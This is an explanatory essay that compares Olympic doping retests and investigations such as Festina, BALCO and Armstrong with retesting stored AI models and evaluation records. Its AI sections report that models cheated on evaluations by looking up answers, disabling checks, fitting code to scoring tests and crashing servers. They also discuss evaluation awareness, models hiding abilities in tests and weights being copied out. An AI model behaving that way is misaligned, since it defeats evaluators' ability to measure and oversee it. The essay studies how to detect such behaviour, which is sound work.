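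A clean report soon after a Games is therefore weak evidence that athletes didn't dope. In April 2026 the International Testing Agency (2026) reported no violations so far from samples taken at that year's Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina. There may turn out to be none, but tests during the London Games exposed only two doping medalists.

### What 2,727 samples from London can't measure

The International Testing Agency's *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* gives the final figures for the largest of these programs. Laboratories retested 2,727 samples and found 73 violations, one more than Kolliari-Turner and colleagues had counted by July 2020. The committee withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. The second number is higher because disqualifying a winner can move up several athletes, who each need a new medal.

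The 73 violations found in 2,727 retested London samples, or 2.7 percent, do not show what share of athletes had doped, because the agency and the committee chose samples according to the doping risk in a sport or country, information from investigations, and the condition of the urine. The yield varied widely by sport and country. Laboratories retested about 135 weightlifting samples, nearly all that were available, and found 36 of the violations there, or roughly one for every four samples. About 480 samples from swimming and the other aquatic sports produced one violation. The United States had the most samples retested of any country, about 230, and no violations, while about 48 samples from Belarus produced 11.

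Russia had 21 violations from about 216 samples. The committee had ordered every Russian sample from London examined after an investigation described a centralized cover-up. Russia's yield may have been lower than Belarus's because its samples were chosen less selectively. The retests may also have missed some cases, since testing the urine alone may not reveal that somebody swapped it.

Comparing Beijing and London shows how misleading the yield of retests can be. The committee retested 1,053 samples from some 4,800 tests in Beijing and caught 65 athletes, a yield of about 6 for every 100 samples. London's yield was less than half that, but its program covered more than half of about 5,000 tests, including many more lower-risk samples. Per 1,000 tests carried out at the Games, retests caught nearly the same number of athletes, about 14 from Beijing and 15 from London.

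Retesting a selected set of samples can also turn up no positives. Before the Tokyo Olympics, Sport Integrity Australia's *No positive tests reported in the re-analysis of long-term storage samples* announced that 100 stored samples from potential Australian competitors had all tested negative again. By the earlier calculation for repeated trials, that result is compatible with a positive rate of up to about 3 percent. A program with London's overall yield would find no positives in 100 samples about 7 percent of the time.

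### Why Rio produced so few cases

The International Testing Agency began retesting samples from the 2016 Rio Olympics in 2023. It announced one adverse finding in March 2024, against a track cyclist, and two that July, against weightlifters. On January 22, 2026, it reported seven more, for a total of ten, and described the program as near completion (International Testing Agency, 2026). On March 27, it reported an eleventh, against an Egyptian weightlifter who had finished fifth (International Testing Agency, 2026). The time limit has since passed. The agency does not appear to have published a closing report like the one for London, so eleven is the sum of its announcements and may not be the official total.

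Some cases are still open. In the latest known decision, on September 18, 2026, an arbitration panel disqualified the Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*. He had given his sample ten years and one month earlier and had finished fifteenth.

Retests of stored samples produced eleven findings from Rio, compared with 73 violations from London. The difference could mean that fewer athletes doped in Rio, but it could also reflect better testing during the Games. Most of the London cases came from a method for detecting long-term metabolites that laboratories introduced after those Games. The Rio laboratory already had that method in 2016, so it could catch many such dopers in the original tests. The International Testing Agency (2023) gave this explanation before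 its retests had found anything.

The share of samples that are positive only on a retest is roughly *d* × (*p*₂ − *p*₁), where *d* is the share of tested athletes who doped, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new methods' chances of catching a doped athlete. Suppose 10 percent of tested athletes doped at each Games. If better methods raised the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.4 for London, retests would find 3 percent of samples positive. If they raised it only from 0.4 to 0.45 for Rio, retests would find 0.5 percent, a sixfold drop with no change in doping. These inputs are also invented, but the real number of cases fell by about as much.

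Testing methods improved a little after 2016. The agency attributes most of the seven findings in January to advances such as detecting new steroid metabolites. Associated Press' *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* (2026) lists four findings for danabol, two for Oral Turinabol and one for ostarine, which has similar effects to steroids.

Selection may also explain some of the difference. The program's first phase, before the 2024 Paris Olympics, concentrated on athletes who were still competing. Fakti.bg reports that when asked about the Bulgarian case among the seven, the agency said it had chosen samples through a risk assessment, not by name, and had retested them because of scientific progress, not new suspicion. The agency didn't state in its announcements of the findings how many samples it retested, and without that number nobody can compare the yield with London's.

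Officers in Rio also collected fewer samples than planned. Cyclingnews' *WADA Independent Observer report highlights anti-doping deficiencies in Rio Olympic Games* describes officers without training, transport or reliable information about where athletes were, who collected 4,882 of a planned 5,380 samples. That 9 percent shortfall can't explain most of the fall from 73 to 11, unless the athletes whom officers failed to find were unusually likely to be doping. The track and field federation had also barred nearly all Russian athletes from Rio. With so many differences, the fall is poor evidence about how much doping there was.

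### Whether storage deters anybody

The committee stored samples to deter doping as well as to detect it. When it announced the retests for CERA in October 2008, Schamasch said publicly that athletes with a guilty conscience would do well to speak up at once. The committee also refused to publish its detailed plan for retesting samples from Beijing and London, arguing that unpredictable testing deters better.

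The London results suggest that the threat of retests was not a strong deterrent. Athletes had known since 2004 that laboratories might retest their samples, and they had seen two Beijing medalists lose their medals. Even so, 28 London medalists doped and were caught by retests. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues cite the sports scholars Paul Dimeo and Verner Møller, who concluded that the deterrent effect is limited. The athletes had apparently timed their last doses so that the methods of 2012 would find nothing, but they seem to have given less thought to the methods of 2016.

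The delay may be part of the reason. For the medals affected by retests, the announcement came an average of 6.8 years after the Games. If an athlete discounts the future by 10 percent a year, a punishment that far away counts for about half as much as one today. A 30 percent chance of a later positive would then deter the athlete no more than a 15 percent chance of an immediate one, which is below the level Lauritzen and Solheim cite as necessary for deterrence. This calculation overstates the deterrent, because many athletes will have retired by then and a ban would have little effect on them.

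But the number of dopers caught doesn't measure how many others the threat deterred. It shows that deterrence was incomplete, and nobody knows how many medalists would have doped if the committee had thrown the samples away. The threat was also largely untried in 2012. The committee only started its first targeted retests of urine that year, on samples from Athens, and the large waves of positives from Beijing and London came in 2016. Athletes preparing for London had seen retests catch a handful of people for one new blood-boosting drug. They had little reason to expect that laboratories would soon be able to detect old steroids for much longer after use.

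Tokyo was the first Summer Olympics for which athletes could prepare knowing what had happened in 2016. Laboratories can retest the Tokyo samples until 2031, so a fairer test of deterrence is still some years away. As with Rio, a low count of new positives could mean that the first tests worked well rather than that fewer athletes doped.

### Results corrected, sometimes in time

Retests are useful even if they don't deter doping. They corrected the results of dozens of events, and the committee used them to try to keep athletes who had cheated in Beijing or London out of Rio. Rapp (2016), in *Multiple Athletes from London, Beijing Olympics Fail Drug Retests*, reported 30 positives from Beijing and 15 from London in a second wave of results, announced on July 22, two weeks before the Rio Games opened. It is unclear how many of those 45 athletes would otherwise have competed in Rio, and some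 had surely retired.

Other retests came too late to keep athletes out of the next Games. The Uzbek weightlifter Ruslan Nurudinov finished fourth in London in 2012 and won gold in Rio in 2016, but a laboratory did not retest his London sample until 2018, when it found Oral Turinabol, according to Sport Resolutions. The first phase of the Rio retests caught two weightlifters in July 2024, before the Paris Games, but neither was due to compete there, according to the International Testing Agency (2024). One of them had won bronze in Rio, the Associated Press reported.

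A corrected result is worth much less to the athletes who should have won when it comes seven years late, partly because they can't recover the sponsorship they would have earned in the meantime. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) waits until every appeal has ended before it reallocates a medal, which can take years more. Dopers don't always return their medals, so the IOC keeps blank ones in stock. One athlete received his gold medal nine years late, in an airport food court, from an official of his national Olympic committee. Since 2018 the IOC has offered six kinds of ceremony for reallocated medals, including one at the next Olympics.

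Retesting can't remedy some losses. Ella Nelson of Australia was the fastest sprinter to miss the women's 200-meter final in Rio, in the only Olympic event of her career. The January findings include a positive retest for a woman who ran in that final. If the case is upheld, the committee can remove that runner from the results, but it can't give Nelson the chance to run in the final.

Dimeo and Møller also argue that retests turn live sport into "meaningless spectacles," because for up to ten years nobody can be sure who won. This part of their criticism seems weaker, because the doubt comes from the doping, and discarding the samples would only stop anyone from resolving it. They accept that retests deliver justice if laboratories store and retest enough samples, and the evidence from Beijing and London supports this.

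### When to retest, and what to keep

Retesting early catches athletes while they are still competing, but waiting allows the use of better methods. An organization can't retest every year, because each analysis uses up some of the urine. For Rio, the agency compromised by retesting active athletes' samples before the Paris Games and leaving a second phase for 2025, late enough to use new methods and just early enough to start proceedings before the time limit.

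Retesting is also limited to the samples that were collected. In Paris, the agency collected 6,130 samples from 4,150 athletes, almost 39 percent of those taking part (WTOP, 2024). The rest have no sample from the Games to retest. Nearly 90 percent of all participants had given at least one sample beforehand, however, and those earlier samples may be more useful. Most of the drugs found in the London and Beijing retests were steroids, which athletes take in training and stop before they compete, so a sample from two months earlier would probably contain more evidence. For Tokyo, the Olympic committee set aside up to $5 million to store samples from before the Games for up to ten years, but the pandemic made those samples scarce. Britain's anti-doping agency carried out 126 tests between April and June 2020, compared with 2,212 in the same months of 2019.

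Kolliari-Turner and colleagues want more testing before each Games and longer storage of samples from other championships. They also advise sports bodies to keep samples for methods that laboratories haven't yet fully validated. These samples could be dried blood spots, or blood in a preservative that protects RNA, which shows which genes are active. An ordinary frozen urine sample will be no use for a gene test in 2035, and anyone who stores AI models for later testing also has to guess what future testers will need.

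## Retests of stored AI models and test records

There seems to be no published case of an evaluator storing a frontier model that had passed a test for dangerous abilities and testing it again years later. Frontier models are too recent for that. But evaluators have found errors by searching the records of old tests, and some have repeated a test under new conditions and got a different result.

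### CAISI's search of its old transcripts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In 2025 it built a tool to search its past transcripts for cheating. A transcript is the full record of a model's inputs, outputs and tool use during a test. CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, from tests in which models used tools to fix software or break into practice computer systems.

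Hamin and Edelman, who presented the results that November, count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between the skill a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice, even if the model broke no stated rule. They divide cheating into two categories. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the task.

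CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the tool has several AI models review each transcript independently and then combines their scores. CAISI began with broad instructions, such as to flag any internet search, because it could remove false alarms later but might never find cases the tool had missed. Staff checked the flags by hand, then narrowed the instructions and clarified rules the models disagreed on. An honest solution to a hacking puzzle can look like cheating because the answer may be hidden almost anywhere, so the models' reviews became much more reliable once they also had the intended solution to each task.

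| Test | How models cheated | Share of transcripts (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check, or wrote code to suit the scoring tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, private version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

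People confirmed every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported, but the tool may have missed others, so the rates are lower bounds. CAISI could have estimated how many the tool missed by planting transcripts with known cheating among the real ones, as WADA does with double-blind samples.

The rates also hide differences between models. The figures for SWE-bench Verified seem to pool five models that each attempted 498 tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini produced all five cases of grader gaming, so its rate was about 1 percent. The private version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. If a model had apparently succeeded in 20 percent of its attempts on CVE-Bench, and 4.8 percentage points came from cheating, its corrected score would be 15.2 percent. An error of that size could easily change which of two models scored higher.

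Failed attempts were far more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly.

CAISI has since taken its coding tests offline and limited internet access in its security tests. It has also told models that crashing the server doesn't count as a solution, which the old instructions hadn't made clear. Unlike a sports laboratory, CAISI could apply the new rule to old tests, because it was correcting a measurement rather than punishing anyone.

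Cheating raises scores, so CAISI's corrections all made models look less capable. But a false all-clear comes from a score that is too low. Transcripts can also reveal some errors that lower scores, for example if a model refused to answer, a tool broke or the model ran out of time. Anthropic noticed that refusals were lowering Mythos 5.1's scores on several biology tests, so for those tests it used an earlier "helpful-only" version, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. But no transcript can show what a model would have done with a better prompt.

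### Repeated tests and revised judgments

Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, found models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent, according to CAISI. Scale AI needed to run the models again because it could tell from old transcripts that a model had looked up an answer, but not whether the model would have solved the problem anyway.

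Sometimes the test software changes the result. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology test that includes images, and reported the scores of two older models under both versions. Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, which seems right, since human experts averaged only 0.221. But a later evaluator who found that an old model scored 0.04 higher than its system card reported would learn very little from the difference.

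A search of old records can also clear a result. Users of SWE-bench Verified found that models could see future versions of the code in the change history stored with each task. Outsiders could use the benchmark's public records to assess how much this had affected its leaderboard. CAISI searched its own transcripts for the same behavior and found that Anthropic's Opus 4 had looked at later changes, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

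Developers have also revised published judgments. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Although this wasn't a retest, Anthropic was responding to new information about how models had behaved in tests, which is what a retest is supposed to provide.

Searching records gets harder as models do longer tasks. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) draws on more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. The investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The records were also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity.

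### What to keep

A frozen urine sample contains nearly everything the laboratory needs for a retest. Retesting an AI model takes more than its stored weights, because the model's behavior also depends on the instructions, filters and software around it.

| What to keep | Why a retest needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights of every version tested | The tested version may not be the released one |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | It changes how the same weights behave |
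| Safeguards, with dates | Filters may block what the model could do |
| Tools and surrounding software | They determine what the model can look up or run |
| Sampling settings | They control randomness and how long the model reasons |
| Test questions and grading rules | New questions would measure something else |
| Transcripts | They show what happened in the original test |
| A working way to run the model | The weights are useless without it |

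The system prompt can change a model's behavior a lot. Anthropic measured how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view when it answered political requests. It did so 41.4 percent of the time without added instructions and 60.2 percent of the time on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt asks for an even-handed approach.

Safeguards can change after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company later cut the blocks by about 85 percent. Someone who tested the product before and after that change could get very different biology scores from what may have been the same weights.

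Evaluators don't always record software settings clearly. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts the others had posted.

If only the transcripts survive, an evaluator can look for cheating, regrade the answers and check whether the developer followed its stated procedure. But the evaluator can't ask a new question, allow more time or train the model on a correct demonstration, the method that restored Cedar's hidden ability in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing exercise. If only the weights survive, the evaluator can do all three but can't check whether the original test was sound. If a new test found an ability that the old one missed, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the developer had used poor prompts, misgraded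 good answers or ignored a warning.

A third kind of check uses both the weights and the transcripts. An evaluator can feed an old transcript back through the stored weights and reproduce the model's internal activity at each step, apart from small numerical differences between machines. A tool invented in 2029 for reading that activity could then be used on conversations from 2026. Anthropic's investigators already examine transcripts in a similar way, using tools that read internal activity, and another model then scores the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 got a high score for evaluation awareness on 43 percent of transcripts from an automated behavioral audit, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the system card gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior. A later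 evaluator with the weights and transcripts could try to find out by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and rerunning the same conversations.

### Two terabytes

Storing models and test records is cheap. Developers rarely disclose how large their models are, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Cloud storage typically costs about two cents per gigabyte per month, so storing that model would cost about $480 a year. Transcripts add little to the cost, since a million tokens of English text take up roughly 4 megabytes.

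Security and upkeep cost more than storage. The file needs at least as much protection as a model in current use, possibly for much longer. To run the model, an evaluator must load the weights into specialized chips. Two terabytes of weights would need at least eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, plus room for the model's working memory. The software must also work with the chips available at the time of the retest, so somebody should restart the model from time to time to check.

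In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

Anthropic gave four reasons for the promise: some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and models might have morally relevant preferences about being retired. Checking old safety claims isn't among these reasons, although the research one comes close, and the omission may explain a gap in the promise. For Mythos 5.1, participants in the human-run biology tests generally used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. A retest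 would need that snapshot more than almost any other file, but Anthropic didn't release it, and the promise doesn't seem to cover it unless the company's staff used it widely.

Anthropic has also kept a retired model, Claude Opus 3, running. It released the model in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, but paid users can still use it, and others can request access through the programming interface, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company hasn't promised this for every model because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A retest would be much cheaper because it needs the model for only a few weeks.

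At present the developer alone decides whether to keep the model and who may test it. The equivalent in sport would be letting an athlete store her own B sample. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic still has the model's files.

Cryptography could solve part of this problem by letting a developer prove that it still has a stored model. When the developer archives the model, it publishes a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if any part of the file did. Outsiders later choose blocks of the file at random, and the developer must prove that it still has them. The outsiders check the proof against the fingerprint. If 1 percent of the blocks were missing, a check of 460 random blocks would miss all of them only about 1 percent of the time. With suitable methods, the proof reveals nothing about the weights, and nobody has to make another copy.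 But a developer could publish the fingerprint of a file full of zeros and pass the checks by keeping that file. An auditor would therefore have to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the real model, which raises the same problems as proving that a bottle contains the right athlete's urine.

Escrow would take the decision to allow retests away from the developer. Under one proposal, the developer would publish a fingerprint with each released version and run its system-card tests inside secure hardware that records complete transcripts. It would then place the tested model in escrow. The escrow would open on terms fixed in advance, for instance once public models had overtaken the stored model on every risk the developer tracks. Outsiders could then check the fingerprint and replay the tests. Exact replay would require software that always gives the same output for the same input, which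 many model-serving systems don't guarantee.

Unlike proof of retention, escrow could preserve the model through the company's bankruptcy and would prevent the company from refusing a retest. But it would also create another copy that could be stolen. A middle course, inferred from how sport handles samples, would be for the developer to store the weights under seal and for an outside body to decide when evaluators may use them.

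### Whether to keep a dangerous model

Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic shouldn't have promised to keep its models' weights. He imagines that a new Claude model has been in use for some time when somebody discovers that it is extremely dangerous, perhaps because it can help build biological weapons. Anthropic would need to shut it down quickly, but if the company kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model or another AI might copy them out. Haggstrom thinks keeping them could be unacceptably reckless if the danger were severe enough, and that this situation is plausible enough to count against promising in advance.

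The objection is serious because the models most worth retesting are also the most dangerous to keep. Haggstrom himself points out that users have often discovered new abilities months after a model's release, and that a capable model might hide its abilities in tests. These are good reasons to doubt a developer's claim that a model is safe, and to want the model available for retesting.

A reader of his essay suggests keeping the weights offline in a secure facility, where safety researchers could study them until a fixed deletion date. This answers much of the objection, because weights on a disconnected disk can't do anything until somebody loads them. A model could escape only during a retest or with outside help. The custodian could also encrypt the file and split the key among five institutions, so that unlocking it would take any three of them. A thief would then need to steal the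 file and compromise three of the institutions.

The danger of storing a model also changes over time, and is probably greatest soon after the developer withdraws it. While the model is in use, copies of its weights already sit on many servers, so one offline copy adds little risk. After withdrawal, the stored copy may be the only one left, and it then accounts for most of the remaining risk. A few years later, other models may have the same ability, and a thief would gain less by stealing the old one.

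Deletion could still be justified in an extreme case. But if a developer could delete a model as soon as somebody called it dangerous, it could also destroy the evidence that its safety claim was false. It would be better to let independent evaluators examine the model before it is deleted, and to keep the transcripts and the fingerprint afterward. This may be too slow, though, if thieves are already inside the company's network.

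### Checking the November 2026 judgment in 2029

If an evaluator in 2029 checks Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, they should use the wording in force in November 2026, because Anthropic sometimes updates its thresholds. But unless Anthropic answers Mowshowitz's question about what result would have changed its decision, the company and the evaluator may agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model crossed the threshold.

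The evaluator would also need more than one version of the model. Anthropic ran its automated CB-2 tests on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but ran most of the human-run tests on other versions. It noted that some of the weaknesses participants reported, such as overconfident plans and guessed figures, might be more pronounced in the helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic based its conclusion that the model was below the threshold on these weaknesses. If it tested Mythos 5.2 in the same way, the evaluator should retest the final version to see whether it has them to the same degree.

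Regrading would be the cheapest first step. The 32 participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise left written reports, and a new panel could score them without knowing the original grades. More graders would help, because experts can disagree. Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about that model but warns that the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. If a model could give help at the level of a world-leading specialist, but each expert had only a 20 percent chance of drawing it out, the chance that every expert would miss it would be 51 percent with three experts and less than 4 percent with fifteen.

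The evaluator could next rerun the automated tests with larger budgets. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that human participants in a test of RNA design had between two and ten times the model's resources. At the launch price of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic gives as $40 per million output tokens, a run of 100 million tokens would cost about $4,000, so the evaluator could afford several runs at each budget.

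Repeating the human exercise would be harder. Participants in 2026 said whether they could have finished within 16 hours without the model, but scientists in 2029 will have different skills and habits. The 2026 teams also reported significant operational problems, some caused by the product and its tools rather than the model. Better tools might therefore improve the results even if the weights stayed the same.

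The internet will have changed too. Participants in the Mythos 5.1 exercises had web search, and those testing Mythos 5.2 may have had it too. A 2026 model that can search the web in 2029 may find research from the intervening years and present it as its own idea. This would be solution contamination, much like a model looking up a later version of the code on SWE-bench Verified. The evaluator would need a collection of pages from before November 2026, which somebody would have to save now.

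The evaluator should therefore test the model twice, once with the tools of 2026 and once with those of 2029.

| Does the model reach the threshold? | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| With neither set of tools | The judgment has passed a harder test, though an ability could still be hidden |
| Only with the 2029 tools | The judgment may have been right at release but became wrong later |
| With the 2026 tools | The judgment was probably wrong at release |

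Better tools can add to what people are able to do with a stored model. This has no close counterpart in sport, because a better instrument doesn't change what was in the urine. Whether Anthropic made a mistake in judging a model safe would then depend on when those tools appeared and whether anyone could still use the model. A developer that keeps a model available for two years is implicitly claiming that it will remain safe with tools developed during that time.

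### What a contrary result could still change

If the evaluator found in 2029 that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, nobody could undo the access people had already been given. Anthropic could search whatever usage records it had kept for signs of misuse. It might find little, because it gave the version with looser biology safeguards only to approved organizations. A wrong judgment about the threshold would therefore do less harm than if everyone had used that version.

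The result could also undermine other judgments that, like the one on Opus 5.5, depend on earlier judgments. Anthropic placed Sonnet 5.5 below CB-2 because it had placed the more capable Opus 5.5 there, and it did the same for Haiku 5.5 partly because that model was less capable than several the company had already cleared. It released both Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with narrower biology safeguards than Opus 5.5 had. The company will probably compare future models with Mythos 5.2 in the same way.

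Mythos 5 may be a better model to retest first than the later Mythos 5.2. Anthropic called its CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Sports bodies choose which stored samples to retest partly by risk. An AI evaluator who did the same would start with the models that were hardest to judge and those on which later judgments depend.

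Rechecking many old judgments would also show how reliable they are. If evaluators rechecked 20 and overturned two, the estimated error rate would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 32 percent. The interval is wide, but no comparable estimate seems to exist today. If evaluators chose the closest calls, as they probably should, the estimate would overstate the error rate across all judgments.

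### Copies that don't run out

Sports bodies have to choose between retesting a stored sample early and waiting for better methods, but evaluators of AI models can do both because testing a copy of the weights doesn't use them up. Ten groups could test the same model at once and again a year later.

Unlimited retests make false alarms likely. If evaluators try 20 independent methods, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. An evaluator who reports a newly found ability should publish how many methods did not find it and show that the result can be repeated. Someone should also search the new transcripts for cheating, because a model that games the grader can appear to have an ability it lacks.

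AI developers replace models far faster than athletes retire. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few months after Mythos 5.1 and retired Opus 3 after 22 months. A retest in 2029 would therefore probably involve a model that few people still used. It could hold the developer to account, improve methods for testing newer models and perhaps discourage careless claims, but it would come too late to prevent most harm from that model.

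An early retest could do more to prevent harm. After its September observations on Mythos 5.2, METR published a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information and to which it refers readers for its fuller view. An evaluator of biological risks could likewise schedule a retest three months after release, when users have discovered better prompts and the developer can still tighten the safeguards. The developer would then have to keep the tested versions available from the first day, not just archive the weights when it retires the model.

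## Investigations of doping that tests did not expose

Retesting a stored sample can expose doping only if the sample still contains evidence and someone decides to look for it. Three of the biggest doping scandals in sport came to light instead through a customs search, a syringe sent in by a coach, and the testimony of teammates.

### A car at the Belgian border

On July 8, 1998, French customs officers stopped Willy Voet near the Belgian border. Voet was a soigneur (a masseur and general helper) for the Festina cycling team. He was driving to the Tour de France with more than 200 doses of EPO, along with growth hormone and testosterone. Within ten days the team's director, Bruno Roussel, had admitted that Festina ran an organized doping program under medical supervision, and the Tour had expelled the team. Most of the riders confessed to the police. Their leader, Richard Virenque, did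 not confess until his trial in 2000.

Testing had not stopped the program, mainly because no laboratory could detect EPO in 1998. From 1997, cycling's federation relied instead on an indirect limit, barring riders from racing if red cells made up more than 50 percent of their blood. A rider with a natural level of 43 percent could use EPO to reach 49 and still race, and riders could check their own level with a small centrifuge. The limit probably discouraged the most dangerous doses, but it also gave riders a level to aim for.

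A urine test for EPO became available in 2000. French researchers later used it on stored samples from the 1998 Tour de France and found the drug in many of them, including the winner's. A French Senate inquiry published the riders' names in 2013.

The customs officers did not need a laboratory to expose the scheme because they had the actual drugs. They and the police could also search a car, hold a suspect and compare his story with other people's, powers that doping control officers lack.

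### A syringe and an unknown steroid

In June 2003 Trevor Graham, a sprint coach, anonymously telephoned USADA, the American anti-doping agency. He then sent the agency a used syringe that he said contained a steroid tests couldn't detect. The supplier was BALCO, a nutritional supplement company near San Francisco.

USADA sent the residue to Don Catlin's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. The chemists worked out the structure of the steroid, which nobody had described before, and named it tetrahydrogestrinone, or THG. They then made some to confirm the identification, and gave it to a baboon to learn what a urine test should look for. Laboratories using the new test found THG in several leading athletes' samples that had earlier passed as clean. USADA announced the discovery that October, about four months after the call.

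The standard screen had missed THG because laboratories looked for the chemical signatures of steroids they already knew, and because the usual way of preparing a sample broke THG down before the instrument could measure it. Catlin had caught another unmarketed steroid, norbolethone, a year earlier, but chemists had recorded its signature during clinical trials in the 1960s, whereas THG had no such record. *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens* warns that chemists could modify known hormones to produce an almost limitless number of steroids that are not on the detection list. It describes an alternative method, which tests whether a sample activates the body's receptor for male hormones, whatever the molecule looks like.

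Graham had an interest in exposing BALCO, which supplied his athletes' rivals, and a jury later convicted him of lying to federal investigators about his own dealings with a drug supplier. But the THG test depended little on his honesty, because the chemists could check the syringe's contents themselves.

Federal agents had been investigating BALCO separately since 2002 and raided it in September 2003. Testimony and the records they seized incriminated athletes who had never tested positive for THG.

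### Armstrong's teammates

The case against Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times in a row from 1999, relied much more on testimony. He often pointed to the hundreds of drug tests he had passed. But he had tested positive for cortisone in 1999, which the cycling federation accepted as medical treatment, and had a suspicious result for EPO in 2001, and neither led to a ban.

USADA's *Reasoned Decision of the United States Anti-Doping Agency on Disqualification and Ineligibility*, issued in October 2012, describes how the case against Lance Armstrong began. In 2008 the agency pursued a less famous cyclist, Kayle Leogrande, without a positive test. Leads about his suppliers pointed the agency toward Floyd Landis, Armstrong's former teammate. In April 2010, Landis met the agency's chief executive and discussed his own doping and other people's.

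USADA then held off on most interviews while federal prosecutors investigated. The prosecutors dropped their case in February 2012 and gave USADA no evidence. Between March and June, USADA interviewed most of its witnesses, and on June 12 it notified Armstrong that it was opening a case. He sued, lost, and declined a hearing before arbitrators. In August, USADA banned him for life and disqualified his results from August 1998 onward.

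*Statement From USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart* reports sworn testimony from 26 people, including 15 riders, 11 of them Armstrong's former teammates. USADA also had financial records showing that Armstrong had paid more than $1 million to a company controlled by Michele Ferrari, the doctor who organized the doping. Emails showed that the two were in contact when Armstrong claimed they no longer worked together.

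The decision lists four ways the team avoided positive tests. Riders stayed away from testers while a drug was detectable, used substances and methods that laboratories couldn't detect, learned the limits of each test, and relied on small doses of EPO and saline infusions, which dilute the blood. The probability models and dosing experiments would predict most of these weaknesses.

Testimony has weaknesses too. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *26 people testified against Lance Armstrong*, Armstrong's lawyer dismissed Landis and another former teammate, Tyler Hamilton, as "serial perjurers." Both had denied doping for years. But 26 witnesses, together with the payments and the emails, would be hard to explain away, especially since the witnesses included George Hincapie, one of Armstrong's most loyal teammates. Armstrong never cross-examined any of them. He admitted doping in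 a television interview in January 2013.

Several of the charges would have needed this kind of evidence even if the laboratory tests had been perfect. USADA found that Armstrong had supplied drugs to teammates and pressed them to dope. A positive urine test can show that an athlete has taken a drug, but not who supplied it or who else was involved.

### Proof without a positive test

The World Anti-Doping Code allows an agency to prove doping by "any reliable means," which include admissions, witnesses, documents and the biological passport. The agency must convince the hearing panel to its "comfortable satisfaction," a standard higher than the balance of probabilities but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 2005, arbitrators banned the sprinters Tim Montgomery and Chryste Gaines in BALCO cases without a positive test, relying mainly on testimony from another sprinter, Kelli White,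 that both had admitted using a steroid.

USADA argues that the rule is necessary because, at any given time, laboratories can't detect many of the banned drugs and methods. The rule also makes passing a test less valuable to an athlete who dopes, because anyone who helped could still expose the doping.

The Code gives those people a reason to talk. The first edition let an agency cut a ban by up to half if the athlete gave substantial assistance in exposing other people's violations. The 2009 edition raised the maximum to three-quarters, and since 2015 WADA has been able to approve larger reductions in exceptional cases. The agency suspends part of the ban instead of cancelling it, so it can restore the full ban if the athlete stops cooperating. Six active riders who testified about Armstrong's team received six-month bans instead of the usual two years.

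A witness who gains from accusing somebody may exaggerate. The larger the reward, the more an agency needs documents or independent witnesses to support the accusation.

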